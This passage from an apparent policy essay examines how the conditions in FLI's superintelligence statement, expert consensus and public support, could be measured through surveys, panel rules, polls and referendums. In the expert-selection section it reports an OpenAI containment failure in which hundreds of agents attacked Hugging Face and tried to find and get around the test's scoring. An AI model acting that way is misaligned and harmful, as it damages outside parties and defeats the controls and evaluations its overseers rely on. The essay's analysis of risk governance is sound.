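No tolerable limit on risk would be high enough to include the estimates of close to 95% of respondents. In Kauk's figures for the 2023 round, the middle 90% of estimates ran from 0% to 70%, so the limit would have to be 70% to include 95% of them.

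The survey results in the table don't show whether the consensus condition holds, because respondents estimated the overall danger from AI, taking into account whatever they expected governments to do. A commenter under Hanania's essay points out that some optimistic forecasts probably assume that governments will ban or curb the technology. A researcher who is sure that a ban will last might answer 1% and still think that lifting it would be catastrophic, so a low median would be poor evidence for ending the ban.

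In the 2023 round, AI Impacts asked some respondents a question closer to FLI's word "controllably", about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median was 10%, against 5% for the general question. Logically, the general question should have had a median at least as high, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. The wording alone can evidently change the answer by a factor of two.

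The researchers were divided almost evenly on policy in December 2024. When asked which worldwide pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. They agreed more about research, with 72% wanting more work on AI safety. Portfolio also mentions a different survey of over 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. This is consistent with the 10% median, since someone can take a 10% chance of disaster seriously and still name a problem they meet every day.

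Newer polls suggest more support for slowing down, but they are weaker evidence. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, and nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years, although 48.5% expected AI to have good effects in the long run. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two figures may overlap, since Sandle's also includes people who would stop development.

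Interviews provide more detail from fewer people. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, though university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

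None of these questions is about whether superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably. AI Impacts collected its latest answers ten months before FLI published the statement, so it could not have asked about its wording. To test the consensus condition, a survey would have to describe the rules that would replace the ban, so that researchers could judge what developers would do under them. One question might be: "If governments lift the ban next year and adopt the attached licensing rules, what is the probability that superintelligence will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment within fifty years?" A second question would be about the probability that people will remain able to correct the system and switch it off throughout those fifty years.

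## Who would count as an expert

FLI's sentence requires a scientific consensus but doesn't specify the field. No established discipline covers superintelligence. The forecast depends on both machine learning and the behaviour of companies and states, and few people have studied both. Whoever chooses the experts could therefore decide the result in advance.

### The candidate groups

Machine learning researchers are the obvious first candidates, because they understand how training works and there are tens of thousands of them. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the report on AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) consider them among the people best placed to make educated guesses about the technology. But they add that these researchers have no special skill at forecasting and may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI. Most do not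 work on safety. They also have a stake in the answer, since a long ban could cut funding for their field, and people seldom choose a career they expect to do great harm.

Alignment and safety researchers study whether superintelligence can be made safe, so they are probably the most likely to spot a gap in a developer's safety case. But many entered the field because they were already worried, and their grants depend on other people continuing to take the problem seriously, which could bias them toward overstating the risk. Some could also understate it, because someone who has spent ten years on a safety method may be too ready to believe that it works.

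AI company staff can use models that nobody outside the company has seen, and they know about failures their employers never published. A certifying body that left them out would have to rely on the developer's own description of its systems. But their salaries and shares may depend on the ban ending. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research filmed with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

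Some staff sound pessimistic despite their financial interest. In the same series, Neel Nanda, also of Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half. Palisade acknowledges that its sample is unrepresentative because it approached people through its own contacts and included disproportionately many members of safety teams. Nanda also said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. If others feel the same, employees who think their work is making things worse gradually leave, and a survey of current staff would miss them. Including former staff could partly correct for this, though their knowledge of unreleased models goes out of date within months.

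Staff may also say different things to different audiences. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, claims that executives express fears in private that they soften for the press, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). If he is right, a certifying body would get more honest answers from an anonymous survey. The body would also need to know each respondent's employer and shareholdings, so an independent office would have to check identities and interests before removing the names.

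Security engineers are easy to overlook, but much of what FLI calls control is their ordinary work. They assume that an opponent is looking for a way through a barrier, and they try to find it first. In OpenAI's containment failure of July 2026, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined the attack on the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored and get around it. An engineer who had never studied alignment could have asked whether the test environment was really isolated. But the profession rewards finding weaknesses, so its members may be reluctant to call anything safe. They also have more practice at stopping human intruders than at stopping a system that could outthink them.

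Because FLI's sentence uses the word "will", scholars of institutions and risk would also count as experts, including political scientists, lawyers and people who study industrial accidents. They can judge whether inspectors would catch a developer who skipped a safety step, or whether a rival state would keep to an agreement. But many of them would have to rely on a company's own account of what its system can do, and those who study disasters may expect more disasters than other experts do.

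This last group is hard to limit. The MIT Delphi panel included policy advisers and governance specialists, and IDM mentions that two members worked for the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. That mix suited a study that also covered effects on sectors such as finance, but it is harder to see why a bank employee's opinion on controlling superintelligence should count as much as an alignment researcher's.

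### How much the choice changes the answer

In some surveys, where respondents work makes little difference to their answers. Academics and industry researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had the same median answer, 5%, to the question about extinction. In the peer-reviewed version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that seniority also had little effect on how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was. Where respondents had studied and how much they had thought about the question mattered more. The median was 10% for those who took their first degree in Asia and 5% for those who took it in North America or Europe. It was 9% for people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% for those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues note about a similar comparison that thinking more may improve a prediction, but people who are worried may also think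 more.

The equal medians for academia and industry are weak evidence about company staff who can use unreleased models from OpenAI or Anthropic. "Industry" covers anyone at a firm who publishes at the leading venues, and few of those people have that access.

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found a much wider split between safety researchers and everyone else. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine learning conference, and analysed 111 responses. Respondents rated statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

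| Statement (average rating) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

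The first statement is close in meaning to the word "controllably", and the safety researchers' average on it differs from the academics' by more than a point and a half. But the groups are tiny. The safety researchers' averages are all consistent with a group of seven people, and the industry averages with a group of fourteen. Most of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study, so they had probably read and discussed much of the same material.

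Field suspects that some scepticism comes from ignorance of safety research. In his sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the theory behind the worry about power-seeking. (His abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Among people who knew about scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we can always turn a misbehaving system off, compared with 41% of the rest.

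Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Field also gave each respondent a short passage to read, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article. Their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes' reading doesn't give someone knowledge of a field, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the arguments. A certifying body that required knowledge of safety research might select for worry as well as competence, but without that requirement it would be asking many people about ideas they had barely heard of.

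The safety researchers had a gap of their own. They knew less than the other groups about some standard machine learning techniques.

Skill at forecasting is another possible qualification. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among 15 experts on existential risk in general. If the highest acceptable risk were 1%, at least half of the superforecasters would call AI safe enough and at least half of the AI experts would not. But the samples were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median ran from 0.49% to 10%, so that median could be above or below 1%. Superforecasters also earned their record on questions that resolved within a few years.

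In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk so that they could find out why. The eleven concerned participants, all specialists in relevant subjects, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The eleven sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute recruited these people because they disagreed strongly, so the gap is not an estimate of how divided experts are in general. But an organiser who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing which well-informed people to invite.

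Letting people volunteer creates a similar problem. Among the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 73% claimed professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Three quarters of the group gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which used a fixed list of published researchers, 38% gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard was more worried still, with a median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment in the 40–60% band before the event began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap between this audience and AI researchers partly to self-selection. This was not a panel of experts, but an open call for experts would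 attract people in much the same way.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 experts have read a developer's safety case, and the ban can end only if 90% of them judge the risk to be within an agreed limit. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Group | Members | Put the risk within the limit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | 600 | 588 | 98% |
| University machine learning researchers | 280 | 266 | 95% |
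| Alignment and safety researchers | 60 | 33 | 55% |
| Security engineers | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Scholars of institutions and risk | 30 | 26 | 87% |

If everyone counts equally, 940 of the 1,000 (94%) agree and the test passes. If the certifying body excludes company staff, 352 of the remaining 400 (88%) agree and the test fails.

A cap is the natural compromise. Let w be the share of the total vote that company staff receive. The overall level of agreement is then

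0.98w + 0.88(1 − w) = 0.88 + 0.10w,

which reaches 90% when w is 20%. With a cap of 25%, agreement is 90.5% and the ban may end. With a cap of 10%, it is 89% and the ban stays. No expert has changed their mind, and both caps sound reasonable, so officials would have to set the cap, like the limit on risk, before seeing any votes.

Excluding staff could make the test stricter or more lenient. If staff are more worried than academics, as the people in Palisade's interviews may be, leaving them out could turn a failure into a pass. A certifying body should therefore base any exclusion on the conflict of interest itself, not on a guess about how it biases the answers.

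Also, 45% of the safety researchers disagree, which is not visible in the pooled figure of 94%. The certifying body could require 90% agreement in every group, but then seven of the 60 safety researchers could keep the ban in place, and both sides would fight over who counts as a safety researcher. Under a milder rule, the body would publish each group's result and require the developer to answer the objections of any group below 90%. This seems better to us, because the dissenters' reasons matter more than their number.

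### How an outsider can judge experts

Ministers and voters would have to choose between experts whose arguments they can't fully follow. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman identified five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to make this choice: how well each expert argues and answers the other side, how many other experts agree with each one, how people who can judge expertise rate them (including through credentials), what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

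Goldman was wary of counting heads, because a guru's followers may simply repeat the guru's opinion. Suppose that expert X says a system is safe and expert Y agrees. The weight of Y's agreement depends on the ratio

P(Y agrees | X says safe, and it is safe) / P(Y agrees | X says safe, but it is not).

If Y would agree with X whether X was right or wrong, both probabilities are 1, their ratio is 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Y's agreement is useful as long as Y would be less likely to agree if X were wrong, even if Y isn't completely independent of X.

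Goldman found track records the most promising evidence of expertise. A layperson who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. For superintelligence, a certifying body could ask candidates to predict what the next generation of models will do, including how often safeguards will fail, and score the predictions a year later. Candidates who did badly on weaker systems would be hard to trust on stronger ones, although a good score would not guarantee that they would judge stronger systems well.

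In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that ordinary citizens with an internet connection can do this sort of checking. She ranks people by expertise, from those without scientific training up to the leading active researchers in the relevant field. She then looks for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest or misleading claims, and of irresponsibility, such as evading peer review or repeating an argument without answering its critics. Finally, she asks whether the trustworthy experts agree.

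Anderson's main example is climate change, where it is fairly clear who the top experts are. Superintelligence involves several fields, each with its own ranking of expertise. A famous machine learning researcher may rank near the bottom in international law, and a security engineer near the bottom in alignment. Anderson's method works better if the certifying body splits the forecast into parts, asking alignment researchers whether the goals are safe, security engineers whether the containment would hold, and institutional scholars whether developers would follow the rules. Someone would still have to combine the answers, and the combined chance of safety could be lower than any single answer suggests. If the case for safety needed three independent claims to be true, and experts gave each a 97% chance, the chance that all three were true would be only about 91% (0.97³).

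Her tests of honesty would count against company staff, who have an interest in the result and whose employers keep much of the evidence secret. The best argument for including them anyway comes from the work of Boaz Miller, also a philosopher. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), he asks when shared knowledge explains an agreement better than shared interests or luck. He proposes three conditions: the experts mean the same things by their terms and share basic standards of evidence, different lines of evidence seem to support the conclusion, and the people who agree are socially diverse. If company staff, academics with no stake in the companies and researchers from rival countries all judged a system safe, self-interest would be a poor explanation of their agreement.

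AI experts may not yet meet the first of Miller's conditions. Field found that his respondents' beliefs clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Two experts could both answer "controllable" while one is thinking of software and the other of a rival species. Their agreement on safety would mean little until they agreed on what would count as failure.

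### How existing panels choose their members

About thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominate a representative to the expert panel for the International AI Safety Report. The panel advises Bengio and his writing team, who decide what the text says. Nominating members gives governments a reason to take the findings seriously, but it does not ensure that the panel covers every relevant field, and a government could choose someone for loyalty.

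The United Nations tried a more open method for its Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The rules are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Secretary-General issues an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 people, and the General Assembly appoints them to serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN system employees may not join. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep these disclosures current.

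Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Those appointed came from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and their term began on 12 February 2026, according to Minkara.

Several of these rules would be useful for the consensus condition, but they have gaps. Disclosure reveals a conflict of interest to the appointing body but doesn't settle what the body should do about it. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, Ukraine raised a potential conflict involving an expert nominated by Russia. The United Nations meeting record mentions the expert's role in managing a leading state-owned bank. The resolution doesn't specify which interests disqualify a candidate, and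 the Assembly approved the whole list in a single vote. Particle's *UN General Assembly Approves 40-Member AI Panel Over U.S. Objection* gives the result as 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

The limit of two members per affiliation stops any one company from holding more than 5% of the seats, but it doesn't limit companies as a group. Ten companies from ten countries could fill half the panel without breaking either numerical limit. The nationality limit, by contrast, is too restrictive. Only two of the 40 members may be American, although most of the leading AI companies and many of the researchers who study their systems are American.

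The UN panel could not act as the certifying body under its present mandate. Its job is to write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and present it at the UN's Global Dialogue. Military AI is outside its remit, so it could not assess a superintelligence project run by a defence ministry.

A panel for the consensus condition would do better to allocate seats by field, with limits on nationality as a secondary rule. Company staff could give evidence, answer questions and open their models to inspection, but not vote. The panel could publish their opinions separately so that readers could see whether insiders and outsiders agreed. The appointing body would have to fix the membership rules before any developer submitted a safety case. These rules would not settle who chooses the appointing body, a problem that also affects the advisory board in the bill by the American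 legislators Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. If the government that chose the panel also owned shares in the developer, or wanted its country to have superintelligence first, it would have a conflict of interest that disclosure by the panel's members would not remove.

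## How strong public support could be measured

A certifying body would need evidence of what ordinary people want to decide whether the public condition had been met, and could not settle this by asking experts. FLI released an opinion poll with its statement, and supporters of a ban still quote two of the figures, 64% and 5%. These figures measure how Americans felt about building superintelligence in 2025, but they don't show whether people would agree to end a ban.

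### The 2025 poll

Bryson Gillette reports the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a panel. It weighted the answers to match the national population and gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" that closely matches FLI's definition of superintelligence. They also read that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. Bryson Gillette then grouped them by how they thought the technology should be developed.

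| Position on superhuman AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| "Ambiguous" | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Everyone else | 4% |

The 34%, 11% and 4% come from subtracting published figures, so rounding could have shifted them by about a point. The first two rows make up FLI's 64%, a group Bryson Gillette calls "not bought in". Nearly half of this group chose "never", and Bryson Gillette's description of the conditional answer doesn't mention scientists, yet FLI's press release, by Hardin, describes the 64% as people who want "scientific agreement" on safety first. This figure is easy to confuse with the 64% in the same poll who supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until somebody proves it safe.

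The 5% is more misleading. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents it as the share who support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". These people chose development "as quickly as possible". Someone content with the way companies work today could also have chosen normal business processes, and the two answers together come to 16%. In the press release, Tegmark uses the 5% to claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. His 95% includes the people who would let companies build it through normal business processes and everyone who was ambiguous or unsure.

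### Supporting a ban and agreeing to lift it

The public condition concerns lifting the ban, but none of the polls discussed here includes a question about whether people would lift one. A large majority for a ban today is little evidence of how people would react if scientists declared superintelligence safe.

The 2025 figures allow a rough guess. Suppose a ban is in force and experts announce that the consensus condition holds. The 30% who said "never" would presumably still object, and the 16% who were already bought in would presumably agree. Let q be the share of the conditional 34% who believe the experts. Leaving everyone else aside, support for lifting the ban is

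16% + 34% × q,

which reaches 50% only if every one of them is convinced. For 60%, the government would also need half of the ambiguous and unsure. If q were three quarters, support would be about 42% before counting that last group. And q could easily be low, since one in five respondents did not trust anyone for guidance on AI safety. People may change their minds in either direction before such an announcement, but the public condition could clearly fail after the consensus condition had been met.

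The wording closest to a question about lifting a ban is in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. In it, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed that AI companies should refrain from building AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them". But as with FLI's sentence, both people who never want superintelligence and people who would welcome it as soon as companies demonstrated control could agree with that statement.

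A direct poll question would describe the rules that would replace the ban and the experts' conclusions, including the dissent. It would then ask whether the government should lift the ban now, keep it for the time being or keep it permanently. Pollsters could start asking a hypothetical version today. The answers would be weak evidence, because nobody knows what case the experts would make, but they would provide a baseline.

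### Other polls of 2025 and 2026

Verasight, a survey company, asked 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025 about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, to last until stronger regulations were in place. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% were in favour, 16% opposed and 17% not sure. Only 36% were strongly in favour, so the result would fall well short of "strong" buy-in if "strong" refers to how firmly people hold their view.

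Pollsters asked many more questions in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and several researchers publicly warned of extinction. Common Dreams reports that Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill from Sanders and Casar. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) covers a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults. 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* reports that Quinnipiac University questioned 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, and Elbalad News' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the full breakdown of the poll's question about pace. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives the October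 results from AP-NORC, the polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC.

| Poll | What people could answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% / 25% |
| Politico | Pause AI development, continue it, or don't know | 48% / 31% / 22% |
| Quinnipiac | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, slow down, keep the current pace, or speed up | 30% / 47% / 14% / 5% |
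| Reuters/Ipsos | Slowing AI development would be a good thing or a bad thing | 55% / 13% |
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast, about right, or too slow | 64% / 27% / 8% |

In polls taken within a few weeks of each other, support for some kind of halt ranged from 30% to 68%. The polls differed in both their samples and the answers they offered. Politico's respondents had no "slow down" option, and when Quinnipiac offered one, it was the most popular answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Data for Progress asked about a pause and a ban in one question, so its 68% includes an unknown number of people who wanted one more than the other.

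In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. The poll described a ban on systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proves that they would be safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but the same people preferred mandatory safety measures, or "guardrails", to the ban by 66% to 21%. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) interprets support for the ban as mainly a refusal to leave AI unregulated, which seems right. The 21% doesn't measure support for FLI's proposal, though, because most of the systems that the poll's ban would stop would fall far short of superintelligence.

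Poll sponsors sometimes ask questions that are hard to answer "no". In its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), published by the campaign group Demand Progress, Bullfinch Group asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways, "for instance" to develop biological or nuclear weapons or blackmail users, and 63% answered "yes". The question included no opposing argument, and someone could answer "yes" while thinking the danger is small.

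### The figures Sanders quoted

In an October 2026 column in *The Atlantic*, which Inshe.tv summarises, Sanders wrote that 91% of Americans think AI needs guardrails, 74% don't trust the leaders of AI companies and 73% fear that AI could threaten human survival. All three numbers match those in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026.

Each of Sanders's three figures combines two answers. The 91% includes 74% who called guardrails very important and 17% who called them somewhat important. In the second, 45% had no trust at all in the companies' leaders and 29% had "not so much". In the third, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten humanity. Sanders reported the totals accurately, but a majority gave the stronger answer only on guardrails. None of the three figures measures support for a ban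 on superintelligence. In the same poll, 30% wanted to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, which is the closest Quinnipiac came to the pause in Sanders's bill.

### Why answers depend on the question

Earlier questions in a survey can change the answers to later ones. In a 1948 experiment, American pollsters asked whether the United States should let communist reporters in to send back the news as they saw it. When this question came first, 36% said yes. When it came just after a question about whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, 73% said yes, apparently because people who had claimed a right for their own side felt obliged to grant it to the other. In Bryson Gillette's report, ratings of the benefits and risks come before the overall position on superhuman AI. If the questionnaire followed the same order, respondents had just considered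 both human extinction and an end to scarcity and disease, which could have shifted their overall position in either direction. Giving random halves of the sample different orders would show the size of the effect.

Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested this by asking one group whether the best way to ensure peace is through military strength, and 55% agreed. When a second group had to choose between military strength and diplomacy as the best way, 33% chose military strength. The 82% agreement with the AI Policy Institute's statement about control may therefore overstate support for it.

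FLI's poll may contain an example of agreement bias. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do, and 15% scored low. Within this group, an immediate pause until safety is proven was the second most popular approach to AI development, yet 39% also supported unrestricted development. When they had to pick a single position on superhuman AI, only 23% favoured normal business processes or maximum speed. Agreement bias would explain the gap, but so would confusion about the terms.

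Many people also answer questions about subjects they have never considered. When researchers in Cincinnati asked about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which did not exist, about a third of respondents gave an opinion on it. Among people who were not bought in to superintelligence, 55% had at most a basic understanding of AI. But ignorance does not fully explain opposition, because 72% of people who scored high on a test of knowledge about AI's capabilities were not bought in, compared with 49% of those who scored low. Part of that difference may come from the test, which gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down.

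People may sincerely hold an opinion on an issue that matters little to them. Pollsters call the importance of an issue to voters its salience. In July 2026, Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* listed voters' top issues as threats to democracy (28%), the economy (27%), immigration (16%) and healthcare (13%), leaving 16% for all other issues, including AI. Salience can rise quickly. By 20 September, 69% of Reuters/Ipsos respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Two writers at The Argument expect opinion to move once voters feel the effects of AI in their own lives, and one worries that this will take a crisis.

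### Four ways to ask the public

Repeated polls are cheap and can detect changes in opinion within weeks. They can also measure how strongly people feel and include people who would never vote. But respondents answer in seconds, bear no responsibility for the result and usually hear no arguments beforehand. The sponsor chooses the wording and may have a position on the issue. The AI Policy Institute, for instance, says in *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* that it educates the public about the "catastrophic risks posed by superintelligence". A certifying body that relied on polls would need several firms with different sponsors to ask the same published question.

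A referendum gives every voter an equal say after a public campaign, and its result is harder for a government to ignore. It also forces legislators to define "strong" in advance. When Scotland voted on devolution in 1979, the law required "yes" votes from 40% of the registered electorate. "Yes" won 51.6% of the votes cast but only 32.9% of the electorate, so devolution did not go ahead. A similar rule for superintelligence would stop a small, enthusiastic minority from ending the ban on a low turnout. However, AI companies could outspend everyone else in the campaign and might use their own products to persuade voters. The United States also has no procedure for a national referendum.

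A legislative vote is quicker, and legislators can write detailed licensing rules, which voters can't. But people choose their representatives for many reasons, and few would switch parties over superintelligence. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that possible Democratic presidential candidates avoided a direct answer when Axios asked them about Sanders's proposed pause. A legislature could also repeal a ban without testing public opinion.

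A citizens' assembly brings together perhaps a hundred people, chosen at random to resemble the population, who hear evidence and discuss it over several weekends. This gives members time to understand the question. However, a random sample of 99 people has a margin of error of about 10 points, and by the end the members know far more than the public they represent. Ireland dealt with these limits by following an assembly with a referendum. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising the country's abortion law, and 66% of voters approved the change the next year.

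A citizens' assembly followed by a referendum would suit the public condition best. The assembly could examine the experts' case and publish its reasons, and the referendum could then decide. Polls before the referendum could show whether it was worth holding. In countries that don't hold referendums, the legislature would have to take the final vote, perhaps with a supermajority.

### People who volunteer and people who are recruited

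Britain's GM Nation? debate shows how much the method of choosing participants can matter. In summer 2003, the government sponsored a national discussion about whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Anyone could attend one of the hundreds of meetings or fill in a questionnaire. About 37,000 people returned the questionnaire, and more than half of them said they never wanted GM crops grown in the United Kingdom.

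The organisers expected committed opponents to be the most likely to take part, so they also recruited 77 members of the public who were not already involved in the issue. They met twice in small groups, two weeks apart, and looked into the subject in between. At first they were less hostile than the volunteers and much less sure of their views. As they learned more, they became more worried about the risks but also more willing to accept that GM technology could benefit medicine and poor countries. A separate survey of a representative sample that year found that just over a third of people opposed GM food, about one in eight supported it and roughly two fifths were neither for nor against it.

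The volunteers were right about the direction of public opinion but greatly exaggerated how firm it was. The recruited groups were too small to provide reliable percentages, but they showed how opinions might develop when people have time to think, which neither the questionnaires nor the survey could do.

FLI's list of signatures has the same weakness as the questionnaires, since people who dislike the statement have no way to sign against it. FLI's *Superintelligence survey* (2017) was an open poll that invited any visitor to its page to choose among the future scenarios in a book by Tegmark. The sampled poll of 2025 is much better evidence of what Americans think.

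### Votes about data centres

In November 2026, voters in parts of the United States decided ballot measures on data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI. The results don't necessarily show what voters think of AI, even though the votes had real consequences.

However, voters' main concerns were reportedly electricity bills and noise. Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* describes a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community. People's reasons included electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%). RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* covers a different survey, in which only 14% gave negative views of AI itself as their top concern.

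The AI Policy Institute's June poll provides some evidence on the other side. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a centre whose AI systems had to follow safety rules. The rules also protected jobs, so it is hard to tell which part people liked. In any case, voters could reject a data centre because of the noise or accept one for the tax revenue, whatever they think of superintelligence. A vote therefore counts towards the public condition only if the ballot question is about superintelligence.

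### Which public

Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), says in the press release that AI developers have not asked "humanity" whether their plans are acceptable, and that FLI did. But FLI polled 2,000 adults in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people, so its poll does not measure global opinion. A commenter under a repost of the FLI statement gave the American figures and imagined that global opinion was similar. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also relies partly on American polls to argue that the perception of risk is rising globally. Global opinion may well be similar, but people in a poor country could expect more from superintelligence, or could fear that a foreign company would control it.

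A national test is easier to run, and it fits how laws are made because a parliament answers to its own voters. But one country's voters could accept a risk on behalf of everyone else, and they might also want to stop other countries from taking one. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports a 2024 poll of American voters in which 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building powerful AI.

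A worldwide test has to combine results from different countries. Suppose 80% of people support lifting the ban in a country of 100 million, and 20% do in a country of 20 million. Together they have 84 million supporters out of 120 million, or 70%, which would pass a 60% threshold. The larger country would then have imposed the risk on the people of the smaller one. Switzerland handles a similar problem by requiring constitutional amendments to win a majority of both voters and cantons. An international version could require a majority of the world's people and majorities in most countries. If it required a majority in every country, a few thousand voters in a very small state could keep the ban in place for everybody. Some governments also don't allow free polls or votes, so any result from those countries would reflect what the government wanted.

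The risks of superintelligence are worldwide, which is a reason to measure public support worldwide, but a global referendum is so impractical that requiring one would amount to a permanent ban. A workable compromise would be to hold a vote in each country that planned to host development, and to use representative polls and a citizens' assembly to gauge support among people from the rest of the world.

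### How long support must last

Gallup found that American attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. Because opinion can shift like this, a government that wanted to lift the ban could wait and hold its vote in a month when support was high.

Small changes may also be noise. In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September. If both samples had about 1,277 people, the margin of error for the difference is

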